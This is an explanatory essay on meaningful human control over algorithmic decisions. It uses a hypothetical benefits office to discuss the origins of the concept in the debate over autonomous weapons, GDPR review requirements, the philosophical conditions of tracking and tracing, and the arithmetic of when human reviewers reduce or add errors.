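# Meaningful human control and trustworthy reviewers in algorithmic decisions

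## How people and algorithms share decisions

Public agencies and companies use algorithms to help decide who receives a benefit, who stays in jail before trial, who gets a loan or a job interview, and what a medical scan shows. The algorithm can be a fixed rule, such as flagging every claim where declared income and tax records disagree, or a statistical model trained on past cases. Officially, a person usually makes the final decision. Many laws permit these uses only if a person has a real part in the decision. The standard for that part is often called "meaningful human control", which means that a person's reasons and understanding shape the outcome, so that it is fair to attribute the outcome to people.

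The wish to combine people and algorithms comes from an old difficulty in public administration. Judges, social workers and benefits officials have to treat everyone alike, which favours rules, but also respond to individual circumstances, which favours discretion. More rules leave less room for discretion. Algorithms are meant to provide consistency, and a person at the end of the process is supposed to restore discretion. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) describes human oversight as an attempt to get the benefits of both, and doubts that it works.

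### A benefits office

In a hypothetical benefits office, software compares claims with tax and housing records and flags those that look fraudulent. A caseworker checks each flag and either confirms it, in which case the office stops the payments and demands money back, or clears it, and the payments continue. The caseworker is the *reviewer*, the person who must confirm, change or reject an algorithm's output before it takes effect or when someone contests it. An *override* is a reviewer's decision to depart from the output, so clearing a flag is an override.

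If a decision about a claimant takes effect only once a caseworker signs it, the human is usually said to be "in the loop". The office could instead let the software suspend payments by itself while the caseworker watches the day's suspensions on a screen and steps in when something looks wrong. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law already governs such systems, calls this having a human "on the loop". Or the caseworker might see a case only after the claimant has appealed.

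The caseworker's role determines which of the software's mistakes they can see. Someone who signs off every flag sees every honest claimant the software has wrongly flagged, though perhaps for only two minutes each. Someone who monitors the software notices the cases that stand out. An appeals officer sees only the people who complain, and Green points out that many people don't have the means or the knowledge to ask for a human review, and that those who do ask have already been harmed. None of the three sees fraud that the software did not flag, because no caseworker opens those files and the claimants have no reason to appeal.

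Any of these positions can be a *nominal human role*, which exists on paper but changes little or nothing in practice. This is commonly called rubber-stamping. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, describes a Polish example. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to use that authority, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

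Even a caseworker with enough time and the freedom to decide can make mistakes, because people tend to rely too much on automated outputs. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, and it leads to two kinds of error. In errors of commission, the reviewer follows wrong advice despite available evidence against it, as when a caseworker confirms a fraud flag even though a payslip in the file disproves it. In errors of omission, the reviewer fails to act because no alert came. The benefits office's system is partly responsible for errors of omission, because it puts only alerts in the caseworker's queue. In *Human supervision, hybrid decisions*, a review for the research lab of the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) describes decision-makers with the opposite fault, who reject a system's suggestions on principle, and warns that human intervention can make an automated system's results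 worse.

Both faults involve too much or too little trust. Trust is an attitude towards someone or something, while *trustworthiness* means deserving that trust for a given task, through competence, reliability and honesty. Claimants may well trust a caseworker with a kind manner who confirms every flag, and distrust a brusque one who reads the whole file. Similarly, a caseworker with automation bias trusts the software more than it deserves. For the claimant, the most important quality is the combined *reliability* of software and caseworker, meaning how often they reach the right answer together and how consistently they do so.

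### Where the word "meaningful" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from a debate about weapons. The shorter term "human control" was already in use. A group of experts warned in 2010 about losing human control, a US Department of Defense directive used the term in 2012, and in March 2013 a British minister told parliament that weapons "will always be under human control". Article 36, a British campaign group and a founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, thought this assurance was too vague to be worth much. The Ministry of Defence's own doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its sensors alone as a small technical step that could be legal.

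In *Killer Robots* (April 2013), the group Article 36 observed that a human will always set some parameters of a weapon's mission, and that this cannot be enough. It called for meaningful human control over each attack, with three requirements: the operator must have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects; a person must take a positive action to start the attack; and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits Article 36 with coining the term "meaningful human control".

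Article 36 (2016) later reduced the idea to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's indication, without understanding what is going on, does not exercise substantive control. The second premise applies almost unchanged to a benefits officer who presses "confirm" in the same way.

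The group conceded that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open. It preferred "meaningful" because the word is general and suggests human meaning more than an administrative step, but said it was mainly a placeholder for a definition still to come. UNIDIR likewise saw the phrase as a way to approach the discussion, not a solution to it. That openness probably helped the phrase gain acceptance. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why it appealed to states: it did not rule out all autonomy in weapons, people without technical knowledge could understand it, and diplomats could avoid the intractable problem of defining "autonomy". The phrase has since spread to self-driving cars, recruitment software and care robots. Philosophers have made it more precise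 with two conditions, tracking, which concerns whether a system responds to human reasons, and tracing, which concerns whether its results lead back to a person who understands it.

In data protection, regulators used the word to address a more practical worry. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", and an organisation might hope to escape the restriction by having an employee click through the results. The Article 29 Working Party, an EU advisory body, addressed this in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*, adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. The guidelines state that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and it should come from someone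 who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The guidelines list the denial of housing benefit among the decisions with legal effect, so they would cover the imaginary office.

One change between the two versions concerns when the human review takes place. The campaign group Privacy International (2017), commenting on the draft, quoted its example of a loan that an algorithm decides "without any meaningful human input", and asked for a stronger distinction between that case and a human decision based on a computer-made profile. The final text reads "without any prior and meaningful assessment by a human", so the assessment must come before the decision goes out. On that wording, a later review by an appeals officer, however conscientious, does not stop the original decision from being solely automated.

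It is unclear whether regulators took the word "meaningful" from the debate over autonomous weapons, but they certainly shared its worry about a person who presses the button and contributes nothing else. Only seven of the 41 policy documents Green examined from around the world call for human input to be "meaningful", and none of the seven defines the word precisely. Of the rest, twenty restrict solely automated decisions and fourteen emphasise human discretion.

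### Why legislators want a person there

Crootof and colleagues identify nine reasons for putting a person into an automated process, and complain that policymakers rarely state which one they have in mind. Some are modest or even slightly cynical, such as protecting jobs, slowing things down, or showing that somebody has done something. Four of the nine apply most directly to decisions about people.

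The plainest reason to involve people in algorithmic decisions is that they can catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a fraud-detection system called MIDAS that, without human involvement, accused claimants of fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unchecked, and began to take money from wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93 percent of these findings were wrong. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44 percent were wrong. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. The two figures do not come from a controlled comparison, since the cases that reached a person may have differed from the rest, and 44 percent is still a high error rate. Even so, it is easy to see why figures like these lead legislators to ask for a human reviewer.

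Legislators hope that reviewers will catch misinterpretations as well as factual errors. For example, software may read a record correctly but treat a lump sum of back pay as evidence of an undeclared job, a mistake they hope a caseworker will recognize. They also hope that reviewers will notice when a system treats some groups worse than others.

Another motive for having a person sign off on a decision is responsibility. When a system with many makers and users does harm, it can be hard to say who should answer for it, a difficulty that Abbink and colleagues discuss under the name "responsibility gaps". A signature seems to settle who is responsible, but whether it does so fairly depends on what the signatory could have done. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person with the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision may legitimately bear responsibility for it.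 But they also take up the term "liability sponge", from M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang, for a person who takes the blame without having had any real influence. A caseworker who has to close four hundred flags by Friday could end up in that position.

Respect for the person judged is harder to define. The concern is that deciding someone's livelihood by computation alone treats them as an object. On a strong version of this view, which the legal scholar Tal Zarsky has criticized as "neo-Luddite", the mere presence of a human decision-maker shows respect. On a weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, the presence matters because of what the person does, such as hearing the claimant out or taking account of an unusual situation. The weaker version seems better for the benefits office, since it is hard to see how a caseworker who never opens the file shows the claimant respect.

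Finally, a person can give reasons, which a claimant needs to contest a decision. It is hard to argue with "The model scored you at 0.83", but a claimant can answer "You did not report the wages your employer declared in March", perhaps by showing that the employer made a mistake. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman, which found that people regard a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI takes part in it. A person's involvement may therefore make a decision more acceptable even when the explanation was made up afterwards.

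What a caseworker needs depends on which of these purposes they serve. To correct errors, they need the power to change the result. To explain a decision, they need to understand how the software reached it, but they do not need the power to change it. To absorb blame, they only need to be present. So if a law requires "a human" without stating the purpose, nobody can tell whether the human is succeeding.

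The guidelines on the GDPR base meaningful review on the caseworker's authority, competence and access to the data. The EDPS includes results in its definition and counts oversight as meaningful when the reviewer's active involvement improves the decisions.

Tests of form and reliability can give different results. A caseworker can have full authority, good training and the complete file and still keep confirming wrong flags. An office with excellent software and a bored clerk might make few mistakes, even if the clerk contributes nothing to its accuracy. How much the results can differ is an empirical question, and the answer may well vary between a benefits office and a radiology department.

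A legislature can require a signature, a training course or a written reason, and it can require organisations to design for oversight, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. Inspectors can check these things from outside. It is much less clear that a law can make the person who signs good at noticing when the software is wrong, at least without regulating reviewers individually, as states already do with workers in some other occupations.

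## What makes a human role meaningful and the person in it trustworthy

A caseworker can sign every decision a benefits office issues and still have almost no influence on what is decided. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) describe several ways a person can take part in a process without meaningfully controlling it. The person may influence one part of the process but not the part that matters morally. They may have too little information, or too few options, to do more than press a button when a light comes on. Even someone whose action makes a real difference may be unable to respond well under the circumstances, or may misjudge what the machine can do. On this view, the caseworker's signature is not enough to put them in control, even though it stops a family's payments.

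### Tracking and tracing

The account builds on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility for ordinary actions, which holds that people are responsible for what they do when they have "guidance control" over it. The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, meaning that a strong reason to act differently would change what the person does in a broad enough range of circumstances. The process must also be the person's own, meaning that they see how it affects the world and accept that others may judge them for it. Someone with agoraphobia who sees a stranger in trouble on the street but cannot go out to help fails to respond to a reason they fully recognise. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's. But a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly chosen a random procedure,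 so they are responsible for the result.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act. In the benefits office, then, the whole arrangement of software, screen, caseworker and procedure has to respond to human reasons. They call this condition *tracking*, a word they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose someone watches a Wimbledon final on television, sees Federer about to win and switches off. Rain had in fact interrupted the match, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final, which Federer also won. When play resumes, he wins this year's too. The viewer's belief is true and well supported, but it is not knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Nozick's remedy is to ask what the person would believe if the facts were different. For a fraud check, this gives two tests:

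- If the claimant had no undeclared income, the office would not conclude that they had.
- If the claimant did have undeclared income, the office would conclude that they had.

Both have to hold across varied circumstances, including ones that have not come up yet. Good results so far can hide a failure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but detected snow instead, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Fraud software could fail in the same way if most of the proven frauds in its training data came from one housing estate and it learned to flag addresses there.

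The office must also track moral reasons, meaning what the relevant people think ought to count. Suppose the rules excuse a late report when the claimant was in hospital. If the office stops the payments anyway, it fails this condition even if it has every fact right, because the hospital stay made no difference to the result. The relevant reasons may be those of a caseworker, a designer or a legislator, but they must be a human's.

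Tracking does not have to be perfect, so a statistical system can qualify. The threshold depends on the setting, and an organisation can reach it by narrowing the task as well as by improving the machine. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may remain under human control on a road without them. Similarly, a benefits office could restrict its software to mismatches that have only one plausible explanation.

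Philosophers use the word *tracing* for cases like that of the drunk driver, who could not control the car when it crashed but is responsible because of an earlier decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to machines and groups of people. They require at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold that person to account for those effects.

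The same person has to meet both demands. In the paper's military example, the programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that they will answer for it but overestimate what the weapon can do. The same gap could easily arise in a benefits office. The supplier's engineers know that the software sometimes confuses people with similar names, but assume that a caseworker will notice. The caseworker knows that they are responsible for the decision they signed, but assumes that the software matches names properly.

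Tracing also creates duties before any case file arrives. A pilot ought to check, or have others check, whether the aircraft's collision-avoidance system will let them do what they may have to do. A pilot who neglects this can be responsible for a crash even if they could no longer prevent it when it happened. But pilots depend on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them has failed, the responsibility may shift to that person. Designers have to make the check possible. If the supplier treats the triggers for a fraud flag as a trade secret, the caseworker cannot find out whether the software lets them do their job, and the supplier and the manager who bought the software bear more responsibility.

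### What the person needs

Tracking and tracing describe a whole system, and turning them into a job description takes some work. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) come closer to one in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs to do that. They propose four conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient.

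*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference. A caseworker without it can see from the file that the flag is wrong but cannot prevent the payments from stopping. Sterz and colleagues also exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A "clear" button that the office ignores by default would be another.

*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which actions are available and what they would lead to. A caseworker who sees only a name and a red flag can intervene but doesn't know when to.

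*Self-control* means that the person can choose any of the available actions and carry it through. Drugs, lack of sleep, or the job itself can take it away. In one of the paper's examples, supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles may be so uneventful that a normal person cannot help daydreaming. A caseworker, even with full authority and the file open, may no longer take anything in by the three-hundredth similar flag of the day.

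A person with *fitting intentions* wants to do the job properly. A racist who supervises a university admissions system, and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly, has the other three qualities and uses them to do harm. A milder case is a manager who is supposed to correct unfairness in hiring software but also has to invite only the strongest candidates. A caseworker whose bonus depended on the money recovered from claimants would have a similar conflict.

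Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, and that an effective overseer also needs fitting intentions. A racist supervisor who meets the first three conditions is therefore fully to blame but useless as a safeguard. Legislators who want to protect applicants, and not only to have somebody to blame, need overseers with fitting intentions as well.

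The conditions come in degrees, and a measure that strengthens one can weaken another. People may be more attentive when they have to justify their conduct. But if an office demands a written report for every override, a caseworker who senses that a flag is wrong but cannot fully explain why may let it stand.

Epistemic access could mean that the caseworker has the file, the time and the training, or that the caseworker actually knows when a flag is wrong. An inspector can check the first, but a caseworker who has all three may still miss most of the errors. On the second reading, anyone who meets the condition is good at catching errors by definition, so an inspector would have to measure a caseworker's performance to find out whether they meet it. Sterz and colleagues seem to favour the second reading, since they require the person to know that a risk is imminent and which action would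 avert it. The definition holds up well on that reading, but most of the practical difficulty is then in this one condition out of the four.

### Deciding and correcting

The person's place in the process matters too. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human roles by what would happen if the person did nothing, because they find the usual talk of people "in" or "on" the loop too vague. A role is *constitutive* if there would be no decision without the person, and *corrective* if the decision would go ahead anyway but the person could stop or change it.

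A small change in procedure can turn a gate, where software needs a person's approval to act, into a switch, where it acts unless a person objects. For example, software that suspends payments only after a caseworker approves could instead suspend them automatically unless the caseworker objects within an hour. An influential scale of automation puts these two arrangements on neighbouring levels, as if they differed only in degree. But when the caseworker is off sick, claimants lose their money under the second arrangement, which would not happen under the first.

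Baum and Laux use the word "oversight" only for corrective roles held by people who are prepared and able to reduce the risks substantially. By this definition, a caseworker who approves every flag without looking does not provide oversight, even though the decisions can't be made without them. An attentive supervisor who never has to step in still provides oversight, even if they change no outcome, because they would have stopped a bad decision.

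Offices often want the same person to carry out a required step in a process and to monitor that process. This can lead to conflicts of interest and automation bias, because the person is part of what they are supposed to watch. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent person who looks for patterns across many decisions, or designing the software to show where the caseworker's judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

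Long use of a system can also reduce a person's independence from it. A judge who weighs a risk score against their own knowledge of the case could have reached the same judgment without the score. But a clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for years may have learned to see danger the way the system represents it, and may still do so when overriding an alert. That clinician will find it hard to notice what the system regularly misses.

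### What the role is for

Sterz and colleagues measure effectiveness by risk reduction and accept that other purposes would lead to other definitions. Those definitions could differ widely, since Crootof and colleagues collected nine reasons for including a person. The table lists each reason with an example from the benefits office.

| Role | What the person is there for | When the caseworker succeeds |
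|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix errors, bias and poor fit with the individual case | Wrong flags do not become wrong decisions |
| Resilience | To take over or stop the system when it fails | Payments continue while the software is down |
| Justificatory | To give reasons | The claimant learns why the payments stopped |
| Dignitary | To protect the respect owed to the person judged | Someone hears the claimant out |
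| Accountability | To answer for the result | Someone with real influence accepts responsibility |
| Stand-in | To show that the authorities have done something | The office can point to a name on the form |
| Friction | To slow things down | Suspensions go out no faster than a person can process them |
| "Warm body" | To keep a job for a person | The caseworker is still employed |
| Interface | To connect people with the system | The claimant can talk to someone |

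A caseworker who approves everything fails if the role is to correct errors, does reasonably well if it is to slow decisions down, and fully succeeds if it is only to have a person in the job. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a role is meaningful before saying what it is for.

People may also argue for one role while wanting another. Crootof and colleagues warn that professionals who want to keep their jobs can easily present themselves as correctors of errors. Better software might correct errors with fewer staff, but legislators cannot weigh that option properly if they don't know that protecting jobs is also a goal. The accountability role can also hide another purpose. When a liability sponge also shields the technology and everyone who designed, bought or deployed it, Crootof and colleagues call this a "moral crumple zone". They also describe a clerk at a motor vehicle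 office who can take customers' anger but cannot change anything for them, only tell them that the computer will not allow anything else.

### Competence, honesty and reliability

A claimant may know the caseworker's role and still not know whether to rely on the caseworker. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill proposes a simple test of whether the person is competent in the relevant matter, honest and reliable. She has friends who are competent and honest but so forgetful that she would not give them a letter to post, and others who are sure they can do things they cannot.

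In the benefits office, a competent caseworker can tell back pay from a second job. An honest one admits it if they skipped half the files. A reliable one reads the last file on Friday as carefully as the first on Monday. Overconfidence like that of the friends O'Neill describes would be a particular hazard there, because a caseworker who overrates their own judgment will overrule the software when the software is right.

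*Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) emphasizes trustworthiness in specific matters rather than people's attitudes. Bernie Madoff's investors trusted him for almost two decades while he took billions of dollars from them, and more trust would not have helped. In many such failures, one side exploits knowing much more than the other. Claimants are in the same weak position as those investors because they see only the decision about themselves and cannot tell how often the caseworker is wrong. Somebody who sees many decisions has to find that out for them.

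Philosophers disagree about what trust is, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* notes. Some think a trustworthy person must be dependable and also respond to the fact that someone is counting on them. Slosser, Aasa and Olsen, in *Trustworthy AI*, argue that trust is a relation between people and does not carry over to machines. But they see nothing in putting a person into every decision that makes good decisions more likely, and they would prefer institutions to gather evidence on how people and software work together.

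### Four benefits offices

Reliability is separate from control, whether "reliable" describes the caseworker alone, as in O'Neill's test, or the caseworker and the software together. Four imaginary offices show why.

At the best agencies, caseworkers understand the software and have forty minutes for each file. They dismiss the software's mistaken flags and confirm the correct ones. They have control, and the results are reliable. Legislators who require a human reviewer presumably have something like this in mind.

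People can be in control of a decision and still get it wrong. Suppose the same caseworkers have a harder task, which is to decide from bank statements and utility bills whether two people at one address live as a couple. They read everything, discuss the difficult files and override the software whenever they see a reason to, but a later inquiry finds that a third of their decisions were wrong. They are still responsible for those decisions, just as a driver who misjudges a gap while overtaking is to blame because the driver was in control of the car. If control required being right, nobody could be responsible for a mistake.

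An office with so many errors can still have control, although one that tracked the facts too poorly would not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of failed tracking is a naval defence system that, as they tell it, classed an incoming missile as friendly because an ally used the same type. An office that did no better than chance would also lack control on their account. But they require only sufficient responsiveness, not infallibility, and caseworkers can be responsive enough for a decision to count as their own while being far less reliable than a sensible claimant would need to trust them.

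A person can have meaningful control and still be dishonest or have bad aims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. In their view, this satisfies both tracking and tracing, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander understands the weapon. A benefits manager who knowingly tunes the software to produce false flags in order to meet a savings target is in control in the same way.

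A system can also be reliable without anyone controlling it. Software might be right about 98 of every 100 flags because it has picked up a pattern that nobody has identified, while the caseworkers confirm every flag. Claimants are much safer here than in the office that investigates couples, but nobody's reasons shape the outcome and nobody understands how it comes about. The accuracy may last for years, or it may collapse when the office redesigns its application form, as the wolf detector would have failed on a husky in the snow. Meanwhile, nobody can explain the mistake to the two in every hundred flagged claimants whom the software gets wrong.

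Finally, an office with poor software and caseworkers who confirm everything has neither control nor reliability, and a reform may supply only one of them. More time and authority could give the caseworkers control without lowering the error rate, while a better model could cut errors but leave the caseworkers with nothing to contribute. An office that wants both has to work on each and check for each separately.

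### Objections to the idea of meaningful control

Critics can object that the tracking condition is too permissive. If the relevant reasons can be a legislator's, and tracing can lead back to a designer, a system might be under meaningful human control without any reviewer. For example, software that ends a child benefit on the child's eighteenth birthday because parliament chose that age could well qualify.

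The same dispute exists in the weapons debate. Some scholars insist that a person must decide shortly before each attack, while Mark Roorda argues that commanders can exercise enough control earlier by following proper targeting procedures. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require closeness in space or time. But they doubt that today's procedures are sufficient, because requiring commanders to assess a complicated weapon does not make them able to do so.

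Defenders of the account regard the absence of an operator as a strength. A paper on self-driving cars, *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, contrasts the account with classic engineering theories, in which control is mainly a causal link between controller and machine. In the account, control depends mainly on whether the machine's behaviour varies with people's reasons and goals. This works well for decisions based on a date of birth, but less well for fraud, where the reason that should decide a case may be one that no legislator anticipated, such as a hospital stay or a lump sum of back pay. A reviewer may then be the only part of the system that can respond to that reason, so the account supports having a reviewer, as long as the reviewer recognises such reasons.

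The philosopher Linda Eggert has raised a different set of difficulties, which Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Humanwashing* as problems of compliance, dignity and responsibility. They argue that these problems are present in fields such as healthcare and finance as well as in weapons. This is awkward for supporters of human control, because human control was supposed to solve the same problems. According to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025), critics had complained that autonomous weapons would break international law, offend human dignity and make responsibility hard to assign, and the main response was to propose a human in or on the loop.

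The compliance problem in the benefits office is that a caseworker with full control can still approve an unlawful suspension. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept this, since they regard control as necessary but not sufficient for a morally good system. Their view is reasonable, but it implies that a law requiring control does not by itself ensure that decisions are lawful.

Tracing is easier to defend on responsibility, because it is meant to prevent unfair blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that such blame may be hard to enforce in court, since criminal responsibility in particular usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity.

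Tracking and tracing do not guarantee dignity, because both conditions can be satisfied without anyone considering the claimant as an individual. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the idea that delegating a decision to a machine automatically ends human responsibility for it, but a claimant who feels reduced to a data record is complaining about something other than who is responsible. A hearing might address that complaint, but neither condition requires one, so a legislator who cares about dignity has to provide for one separately.

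Another criticism is that the phrase "meaningful human control" has too many meanings. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, observe that even supporters of the idea disagree about what makes control meaningful. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tries to remove an ambiguity from the debate before developing the idea further. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, find no universally accepted definition. They credit the concept to the two Delft philosophers in one part of their chapter and the term to Article 36 in another.

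Wilson and colleagues make a similar complaint about "human in the loop". They call its loose use "humanwashing", after "greenwashing", because it makes a system look safe without saying what the person does. They think part of the trouble is that the metaphor mixes two meanings. If friends keep someone in the loop, that person receives information and normally does not have to act. In an engineer's control loop, a signal goes back to the machine and changes what it does. A caseworker who gets a daily email about suspensions is in the loop only in the first sense.

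A defender can reply that some vagueness is appropriate. Sterz and colleagues call the vagueness in their account essential, because a factory robot and an admissions system need different kinds of intervention and different amounts of knowledge. A definition also could not settle which moral reasons are relevant, so people who accept the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a system meets it, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out.

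These replies defend the philosophical concept well, but they are less helpful to a claimant who wants to know whether an office has broken the law. Crootof and colleagues suggest that legislators state which role the person is there to play, or at least require the companies that build or use the system to state it. "The caseworker must be able to reverse a wrong flag before the payments stop" is much easier to check than "the caseworker must have meaningful control".

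### When a person makes the results worse

Suppose that a bail algorithm on its own would jail 40 of every 1,000 defendants who would have returned to court and committed no crime. Judges who see the algorithm's advice and make the final decision jail 55. Should judges still make the final decision?

The example is invented but plausible. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which, on average, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Abbink and colleagues, who edited a handbook on meaningful human control, warn against overrating it. An automated car does not drive drunk, and they note that if one judges by consequences, there may even be a duty to replace people where machines better protect the relevant interests.

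Crootof and colleagues think that losing some accuracy by involving a person can sometimes be acceptable. They consider the loss debatably worthwhile if it protects dignity, and probably problematic if the person is only there to take the blame. They strongly doubt that an algorithm could predict reoffending better than judges do, but even if it could, they think judges might still deserve a central role because a judge can respect the defendant and give reasons. They are less willing to protect doctors' jobs if the protected doctors injure more patients.

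The two cases differ in who benefits and who is harmed. Keeping the doctors would benefit the doctors but harm patients. Defendants as a group get both the hearing and the added risk of a mistake, so they might reasonably accept the exchange. But the fifteen additional people in jail are harmed so that everyone else can have a hearing, and being locked up by mistake is also an affront to dignity. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that protecting dignity in one way can conflict with protecting people from other harms, including harms to their dignity.

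Sometimes a court could avoid most of the conflict by separating the roles. It could let judges hear every defendant and explain every decision, but allow them to depart from the algorithm only to release someone. The judges could then no longer add to the 40 wrongful detentions. They might release some people who go on to commit crimes, and the public would have to decide whether it accepts that risk. The rule would also limit the judges' discretion, which some would see as a loss in itself.

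The case for accepting worse results depends on the judge listening to the defendant. If the judge only glances at the score and signs, fifteen more people are in jail without having been heard.

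## How much a reviewer adds: the arithmetic of checking

Even a careful reviewer can make results worse, because the freedom to correct an algorithm's mistakes also allows a reviewer to overturn its correct outputs. In the bail example, judges raised the number of wrongful detentions from 40 to 55. They might have released 10 people whom the algorithm would have wrongly jailed, and jailed 25 whom it would have rightly released. Whether reviewers help depends on whether they correct more errors than they introduce.

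### The error rate after review

For a yes-or-no decision, three rates determine the result. Call the algorithm's error rate *e*. The *detection rate*, *d*, is the share of the algorithm's errors that the reviewer corrects. The *false override rate*, *f*, is the share of the algorithm's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. After review, some wrong decisions are errors the reviewer missed, and the rest are correct outputs the reviewer spoiled:

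error rate after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without review the error rate is *e*, so review helps only when *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. Every override of a yes-or-no decision either removes an error or creates one, so this means that more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right.

Suppose the benefits office's software flags 1,000 claims, and a caseworker clears 30 percent of the wrong flags and 2 percent of the correct ones. The table shows what happens as the software improves and the caseworker's two rates stay the same.

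| Share of flags that are wrong | Errors without review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 18 | 88 |
| 5% | 50 | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| 2% | 20 | 6 | about 20 | about 34 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The caseworker is useful in the first row and harmful in the others, because this caseworker's checking reduces errors only when more than 6.25 percent of the flags are wrong. When only 2 percent are wrong, a caseworker who spoils 2 percent of the correct flags would have to catch 98 percent of the errors to fix as many flags as they spoil.

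The 20 errors in the last row are all the caseworker's own, and no improvement in the software can remove them. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) derives the same kind of minimum error rate for readers using software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays. Its equation has the same form but covers only missed cancers. In its example, which uses invented but realistic figures, reader and software together miss 18.9 percent of cancers. Making the software ten times less likely to miss the easy cancers, which are nine tenths of the total, lowers this only to 18.7 percent, because readers do almost as well on those without its help. The same improvement on the difficult tenth lowers it to 17.1 percent. Even with perfect software, 16.6 percent would be missed, because readers sometimes dismiss a cancer the software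 has marked.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* predicts that the gap between what AI could achieve alone and what people achieve with it will widen as AI improves. The table supports this if the caseworker's two rates stay fixed, but they may not. Strigini and colleagues warn that readers may become less attentive as the software gets better, which would lower the detection rate. The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. But a caseworker who learns that the flags are nearly always right may override fewer of them. If 2 percent of flags were wrong and the caseworker still caught 30 percent of the errors, review would help once the false override rate fell below about 0.6 percent.

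That condition is hard to meet. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as signal detection, in which the reviewer gathers clues until there is enough evidence to step in. A caseworker who demands more evidence before clearing a flag will clear fewer correct flags by mistake but also catch fewer wrong ones. The size of this trade-off depends on how well the caseworker can tell correct flags from wrong ones.

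The trade-off can be calculated with a standard version of the model, which *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses to study how people respond to advice. The caseworker in the table demands roughly the right amount of evidence for software that is wrong 10 percent of the time. When the software is wrong 2 percent of the time, someone of the same ability does best by clearing almost no flags. They would catch fewer than 4 percent of the wrong ones and reduce the total number of errors from 20 to about 19.7. Caution can therefore stop this caseworker from doing harm, but to do much good they would need a better way of telling right flags from wrong ones, such as a fuller file or more time.

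### Why an override rate is not enough

When 10 percent of flags are wrong, the caseworker overrides 48 of the 1,000, or 4.8 percent. A colleague who overrode the same share at random would clear about 5 of the 100 wrong flags and about 43 of the 900 correct ones, leaving about 138 errors instead of the caseworker's 88. A manager who compared their override rates would see no difference.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows how much the accuracy of decisions can vary when people follow an AI at a fixed rate. Suppose the AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time. If they override it only when it is wrong, every decision is correct. If they override it only when it is right, a third of the decisions are correct.

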